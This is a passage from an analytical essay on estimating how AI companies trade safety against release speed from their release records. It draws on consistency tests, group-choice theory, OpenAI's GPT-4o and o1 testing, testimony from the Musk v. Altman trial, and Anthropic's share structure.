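How much an error matters depends largely on whether it cancels out over many decisions. Suppose a company's weight λ is 1, and it misjudges the value of each week of testing at random, too high as often as too low. A longer record will bring the estimate of λ closer to 1. But if its managers are overconfident and always expect another week of testing to prevent 30% less harm than the evidence suggests, the estimate will settle at 0.7 no matter how long the record is.

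Deadline pressure also shifts the estimate, but it is easier to find because it affects only some decisions. The observer can estimate the weight separately for decisions made within two weeks of a planned launch and for those made earlier. If the first group implies a weight of 0.6 and the second a weight of 1.1, a single estimate of 0.8 would describe neither. Constant overconfidence would not create a difference between the groups, so to find it the observer would need the managers' written predictions of what each week of testing would achieve, along with the results.

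Hurrying to meet a deadline can be the right choice, because missing it may do real harm. The observer could show the managers the calculation afterwards and ask whether they had chosen wrongly. Their answer would be weak evidence, because seeing the calculation could itself change their minds. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an experiment in which some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for one of them.

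### Forecasting the next decision

A more practical test is whether the weight predicts what the company will do. The observer estimates λ and the noise scale from past decisions and records a forecast before the next one. In the running example, the first four choices give a best-fitting weight of about 1.2. With a noise scale of $50 million, a company with that weight would accept the $240 million week 94% of the time. The company refused it, so a forecast of 50% would have been better.

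One bad forecast could be bad luck, so the observer needs a series of forecasts and a simple alternative to compare them with. One alternative is to use the average interval between recent releases. If a company's recent models came out 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 weeks apart, the forecast is that the next will come out ten weeks after the last. This may be hard to improve on while conditions are stable, because a company with regular habits is predictable whatever it values.

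The forecast from the weight should be more accurate than the simple forecast when something unusual happens. Suppose the next model's test results are worrying and no rival is close. The weight might then imply a wait of 13 weeks. If the company releases the model after 14 weeks, the forecast from the weight is wrong by one week and the simple forecast by four.

For the comparison to be fair, both forecasts must use only what the observer knew at the time. The observer must also decide in advance how to estimate the harm avoided. Otherwise, they could adjust the estimate afterwards until the weight looked right. It would help to add a purely statistical forecast based on the same test results and rival launches, without any assumptions about the company's aims. If it predicts the decisions just as well, the weight adds no predictive power beyond the test results and launches.

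Ten forecasts would be too few to distinguish skill from guessing. On yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company will release a model by a certain date, someone who guesses at random will get at least seven out of ten right 17% of the time, but at least 28 out of 40 right less than 1% of the time. An observer could reach 40 questions fairly quickly by covering several companies and asking about limited and general releases separately.

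Good forecasts would support an estimate of the weight the company gives safety in practice, but they wouldn't necessarily show what its managers want. Evans and colleagues mention a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict the smoking very well and still be wrong about what the person values. Forecasts are most useful when conditions are about to change or have just changed, such as before a new law takes effect or after a rival shelves a model. The simple forecast will still be ten weeks, whereas a forecast based on the weight will predict whether the company speeds up or slows down, and by roughly how much.

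## Companies with several decision-makers and fixed rules

A company can fail a consistency test even if everyone who works there would pass it. In the running example, the company accepted a week of testing that avoided $180 million of expected harm, and later refused a week at the same cost that would have avoided $240 million. Suppose two executives made these decisions. Ana, whose safety weight, λ, is 1, decided on the first model, and Ben, whose weight is 0.5, decided on the two later ones.

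| Expected harm avoided | Break-even weight | Who decided | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $320m | 0.47 | Ana (λ = 1) | Tested |
| $180m | 0.83 | Ana (λ = 1) | Tested |
| $100m | 1.50 | Ana (λ = 1) | Released |
| $60m | 2.50 | Ben (λ = 0.5) | Released |
| $240m | 0.63 | Ben (λ = 0.5) | Released |

Each decision is the best one by the standards of the person who made it, but no single weighting of safety against speed fits all five decisions. If Ana took charge of the next model, the company would seem to have become careful again.

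Executives who decide together can leave the same kind of record. Suppose Ana and Ben settle every decision by compromise, and Ana has a share μ of the influence. The company then acts as if it had a weight of

λ = μ·1 + (1 − μ)·0.5

With equal influence, the weight is always 0.75 and the company's decisions are consistent. But if Ana has 70% of the influence when they discuss the $180 million week, the weight is 0.85 and they accept it. If her share has fallen to 20% by the time they discuss the $240 million week, the weight is 0.6 and they refuse it. The two decisions are inconsistent, even though neither person has changed their mind.

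The weight on safety that a company acts on also depends on its voting rule and on who votes. Suppose three executives put weights of 0.5, 1 and 2 on safety and decide by majority vote whether to delay a release by another week. The executive in the middle is always on the winning side, so the company acts on a weight of 1. If any of them can block a release, it acts on a weight of 2. If the most cautious executive retires and someone with a weight of 0.3 takes the seat, majority voting gives a weight of 0.5.

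### Theories of group choice

Economists developed models of this kind for households, which they had usually treated as a single person. Pierre-André Chiappori's *Rational Household Labor Supply* (1988) instead described two people with their own preferences, who may disagree but never settle on one outcome when another would suit both better. The couple therefore acts as if maximising a weighted sum of the two people's aims. The weights reflect bargaining power, which can change with, for example, each person's wages. The formula for Ana and Ben is a simple case.

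A theory that allows for contradictions can still be tested. In *The Collective Model of Household Consumption* (2007), Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen derived conditions that a household's purchases must meet if its members choose in this way. The conditions resemble the test for a single shopper and require only prices and quantities, so the observer need not know who consumed what. In *Opening the Black Box of Intrahousehold Decision Making* (2009), the same economists applied such tests to Russian couples. They rejected the model of the household as one person but could not reject the most general model of two people deciding together.

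The corresponding test for Ana and Ben is whether the company ever does something both oppose. Both would accept any week with a break-even weight below 0.5 and refuse any week with a break-even weight above 1. If the company refuses a week with a break-even weight of 0.4, no division of influence between them can explain the refusal.

This test works only if the observer knows the two weights beforehand. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler's *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (2002) considers an observer who may explain each choice by any one of several rankings of the options. With n options, n − 1 rankings are always enough to explain any pattern of choices, and when there are many options, almost every possible pattern needs that many. An explanation is therefore impressive only if it uses far fewer than n − 1 rankings.

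Weekly testing decisions are even easier to fit with a theory that has several decision-makers. Two who weigh safety against speed differently are enough to fit any record, because the observer can attribute every further week of testing to someone who would always test and every release to someone who would never test. To learn anything from such a theory, the observer needs separate evidence of who made each decision.

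### The tests of GPT-4o and o1

Several groups at OpenAI each made part of the decision to release GPT-4o in May 2024. According to a Washington Post investigation reprinted in the Sun Journal, OpenAI's leaders set the launch date, and testers then fitted the evaluations for catastrophic risk into one week. Three people said some safety staff felt pressure to hurry. A representative of the preparedness team, which was responsible for these evaluations, said a week was enough to complete them but the timing had been "squeezed".

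The single week of testing covered only the evaluations for the worst harms. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) states that more than 100 outside testers had access to versions of the model between early March and late June, though part of that period came after the launch. An observer who recorded "one week of testing" would therefore understate the total and miss that the tests for the worst harms were rushed.

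The launch plan also had some flexibility, even though the party invitations went out before testing began. In April, the team's representative agreed with leaders including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that OpenAI would launch an earlier version the team had already tested if the evaluations found anything alarming. A good fallback like this makes a company readier to act on bad results without any change in its weight. Suppose postponing the launch for a month would have cost $600 million and launching the earlier version would have cost $100 million. With a weight of 0.5, the company would postpone only to avoid more than $1.2 billion of expected harm, but it would switch versions to avoid anything over $200 million.

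The leaders chose the release date, and the preparedness team decided how to use the week of testing. The team held rehearsals and spent hundreds of thousands of dollars to have human evaluators ready in different cities. An observer who uses the length of the tests to calculate how the company weighs safety against speed is therefore mostly measuring the leaders' priorities. That estimate is imprecise because employees expected the model to pass. If the leaders expected the same, they may have thought a second week would prevent very little harm.

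OpenAI denied cutting corners and promised to allow more time for testing in future, but a year later some of o3's testers had less than a week. Such a promise helps predict the next release only if the people who set its date feel bound by it.

OpenAI released o1 in December 2024. According to its system card, outside testers and the preparedness evaluations used a near-final checkpoint, while several other safety evaluations used the released version. OpenAI described the later changes as incremental improvements in following instructions and formats, and judged that the earlier results still applied. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee who confirmed that some benchmarks had not been run on the released version and was unsure why the company had not communicated this better.

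A company that judges that old results still apply is deciding not to repeat the tests. Suppose repeating them would have taken a week and cost $150 million, and OpenAI thought the late changes had added at most 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a $20 billion disaster. Repeating the tests would then have avoided at most $20 million of expected harm, so OpenAI could have skipped them even with a weight as high as 7.5. Skipping them would reflect worse on OpenAI's priorities if staff had believed that the late changes mattered, or if nobody had asked whether they did.

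### The OpenAI board's dispute of November 2023

Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 over how much weight to give safety. Fortune (2023) relayed anonymous sources who told Bloomberg that AI safety was central. They said Altman disagreed with Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a board member, about how fast to sell products and how to limit the harm they might do. But in December, Fortune reported that Helen Toner, another director, had said the reason was a lack of trust and not AI safety.

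Toner maintained this in testimony for *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that she said no single cause had led to the firing and described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to the board's oversight. Altman told the jury he was honest. An observer should therefore not count the firing as a vote for slower releases, though the directors may have cared about honesty partly because they could not oversee safety without it.

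The testimony is more useful for working out who approved releases. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* reports Toner's account of how the directors found out. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that another former director, Shivon Zilis, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication. If both accounts are right, a weight calculated from ChatGPT's release would describe only OpenAI's managers, not its board.

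OpenAI also had a separate deployment safety board that reviewed new models before release. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #12* summarises a Wall Street Journal account in which Altman said the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner found that it had approved only one. According to the same account, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. The existence of a review process therefore doesn't show that every release went through it.

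Witnesses and lawyers disagreed about whether a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, had a safety review. Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, reports Murati's testimony that Altman falsely told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need the safety board's review. She checked with Jason Kwon, a senior company lawyer, whose account did not match Altman's, and she sent the model through the review to be safe. But according to Piedmont Exedra, Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review.

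Sutskever had included the Turbo accusation in a 52-page memo to the independent directors. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he admitted in October 2025 that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to. He had relied on Murati's word and screenshots.

Murati's account is the best evidence of the three because she was describing her own actions, though she now runs a competitor. The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but that does not settle the matter, because the suit was about OpenAI's charitable purpose rather than how it reviewed one model.

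If Murati is right, a complete list of releases would show only that OpenAI reviewed GPT-4 Turbo and then released it. An observer would credit the company with caution that depended on one executive deciding to check what she had heard. Murati left in 2024, so anyone forecasting OpenAI's later conduct would need to know who, if anyone, made such checks after her.

The directors who fired Altman also seem to have disagreed about how much they would give up to keep him out. Executives told them that OpenAI would be destroyed if he did not return. Sutskever testified that Toner replied, in effect, that this could be consistent with the company's mission. He said his own answer at the time was "definitely" no. He later signed a letter supporting Altman's return, to try to save the company. He could have signed it without changing his opinion of Altman, because acting on that opinion now risked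 destroying OpenAI. He also thought the board had rushed the process because it was inexperienced, so its choices may be a poor guide even to what its members wanted.

### Who controls the company

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but could not make the dismissal last. Employees sided with him, and within days the board agreed to bring him back. Two independent directors then left. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, testified that their replacements lacked the same kind of safety experience, according to Piedmont Exedra. An observer who relied on OpenAI's legal structure to infer how the company weighs safety against speed would have expected the board to prevail.

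Anthropic divides control between a trust and its founders. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk…* (October 2026) describes a trust that elects a majority of the board and whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. The seven co-founders' holding company has a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The founders lose this control if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended.

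Public shareholders therefore gained almost no votes when Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. They could still gain influence, because employees who own shares care about the price, and a company that wants to sell more shares has to keep investors interested. Suppose Anthropic's managers have a weight of 2 and its investors a weight of 0.2. If investors have 10% of the influence, the company acts on a weight of about 1.8. If their influence rises to 30%, the weight falls to about 1.5, and the company will start to refuse weeks of testing that it used to accept, such as those with a break-even weight of 1.7.

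The founders' control protects their priorities, whether they are cautious and keep delaying releases while the share price falls, or careless and ignore shareholders who are worried about a disaster. The trust is supposed to check the founders, but outsiders can't tell whether it is influential or simply agrees with the managers until its directors disagree with the founders about something expensive.

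The pretraining delay that Anthropic announced eleven days after its shares began trading is the first decision in its record as a public company. One decision is far too little evidence to show whether the listing has changed how Anthropic weighs safety against speed, particularly as the company probably began planning the delay before it had public shareholders.

### Decisions made by rule

Companies also limit their managers' choices with rules. According to OpenAI's summary of the GPT-4o system card, the company's framework at the time of release allowed it to deploy only models that scored "medium" or below for risk after safeguards. OpenAI also listed this rule among the safety practices it had promised to follow. If managers apply such a rule faithfully, a release reflects how the people who chose the threshold weighed safety against speed, and those people may since have left.

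Reading a fixed rule as a series of separate choices can produce absurd results. Suppose a company releases every model as soon as it estimates the probability of a disaster at 1.5% or less. It has three models, each with the same risks as the first model in the running example, so it releases each after six weeks. But the amount it loses by waiting differs for each model.

| Model | Cost of another week | Implied range for λ |
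|---|---|---|
| Minor update | $15m | 0.08 to 0.15 |
| Typical model | $150m | 0.83 to 1.5 |
| Flagship | $600m | 3.33 to 6 |

The implied weight is forty times higher for the flagship than for the minor update, although the company treated them identically. The FDA's fixed threshold caused the same problem for drugs. If the people who wrote the rule had a typical model in mind, the middle row is the best guide to their priorities, and the other two rows mostly show how far the rule departs from what they would have chosen case by case.

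Managers who follow a threshold still have a good deal of discretion. They can decide how much time testers get to look for dangers, whether a borderline result counts as "medium", and which version to test. With GPT-4o, OpenAI's leaders could keep the threshold and still shorten the evaluations. An observer should therefore attribute the threshold to whoever wrote the framework and the testing time to whoever set the launch date.

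If managers can amend a rule, keeping it is also a choice. Suppose the framework requires another week that costs $400 million and avoids $100 million of harm. Managers with a weight of 1 might still comply, because breaking a public promise would cost them more than $300 million in trust. The release date would then be evidence of how much they value their reputation for keeping promises. If they amend the rule just before it becomes expensive, the record should list the amendment as a separate decision, with its date and the people who made it.

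### Settling for good enough

Some companies may not weigh the benefits and drawbacks of waiting another week to release a model. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon argued that people seldom have the information or the time to find the best option, so they set a standard for what is acceptable and take the first option that meets it. Someone selling a house, for example, might accept the first offer above a certain price. Simon later called this satisficing. The standard rises when acceptable options are easy to find and falls when they are not.

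A company that works this way releases a model once its test results are good enough. It does not consider whether a seventh week of testing would be worth $150 million, so the release does not set the usual upper limit on λ. If a rival's delay cuts the cost of the seventh week to $50 million, a company that weighs each week with a λ of 1 will wait, because the week avoids $100 million of harm. A company that settles for good enough will still release after six weeks, and an observer who assumed it had weighed the seventh week would wrongly conclude that its λ was below 0.5.

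A company that lowers its safety standard can also appear to care less about others. If three models in a row miss its target for refusing dangerous requests, managers may decide, perhaps correctly, that the target was unrealistic. To judge this, the observer needs to know what the target was before each model's tests and why any changes were made.

Richard Cyert and James March extended these ideas to organisations in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They described a firm as a coalition of groups whose conflicting goals are never fully reconciled. The firm copes partly by attending to different goals at different times. It also tends to search for solutions only after something has gone wrong, and to search close to the problem. An AI company of this kind might concentrate on sales until an incident, spend two months on safeguards, and then return to sales. Its record would resemble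 Ana and Ben's even if one person made every decision.

This account fits the pauses after the July 2026 incidents fairly well, but so does the simpler explanation that both companies learned something about the risk from them. A company that learned something should keep its new safeguards on later models, whereas one that only shifted its attention will let them lapse once people stop asking about them.

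### How to adapt the estimate

Each estimate of λ should come with the dates it covers and a note of who could approve or block a release during that time. The observer should start a new period when the chief executive changes, the board or safety committee gains or loses several members, a new version of the framework takes effect, or ownership changes. At OpenAI, the board's replacement in November 2023 would start one period. Murati's departure in 2024 might start another, if she was the person who sent doubtful cases to review.

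The observer should choose these breaks from events outside the release record, before calculating any weights. In the running example, with a noise scale of $50 million, weights of 1 for Ana and 0.5 for Ben make the five decisions nearly three times as probable as the best single weight does. This is weak evidence of a change if the observer chose the handover date to improve the fit, since there are four places to put a break among five decisions. The evidence is stronger if the date comes from a staff announcement.

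Dividing the record leaves fewer decisions for each estimate. Ana's decisions put λ between 0.83 and 1.5, but Ben refused both weeks he considered, so his decisions set an upper limit of 0.625 and no positive lower limit. With a dozen models and four periods, each period would have about three models. A reasonable compromise is to let the weight change between periods but assume that large changes are less likely than small ones, so that decisions from neighbouring periods still inform each estimate. The observer should relax that assumption after an upheaval like OpenAI's in 2023.

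The result describes a process for making decisions and should be worded that way. Release decisions could support the claim that "under the 2024 framework and leadership, OpenAI released models as if its weight were between 0.8 and 1.5". The claim that "Altman's weight is between 0.8 and 1.5" would need evidence of what Altman proposed, opposed or overruled. Minutes and sworn testimony can supply some of this. If they showed that a chief executive had argued for another week of testing and lost the vote, the release would still be evidence of the company's weight, but the argument would be better evidence of the chief executive's own.
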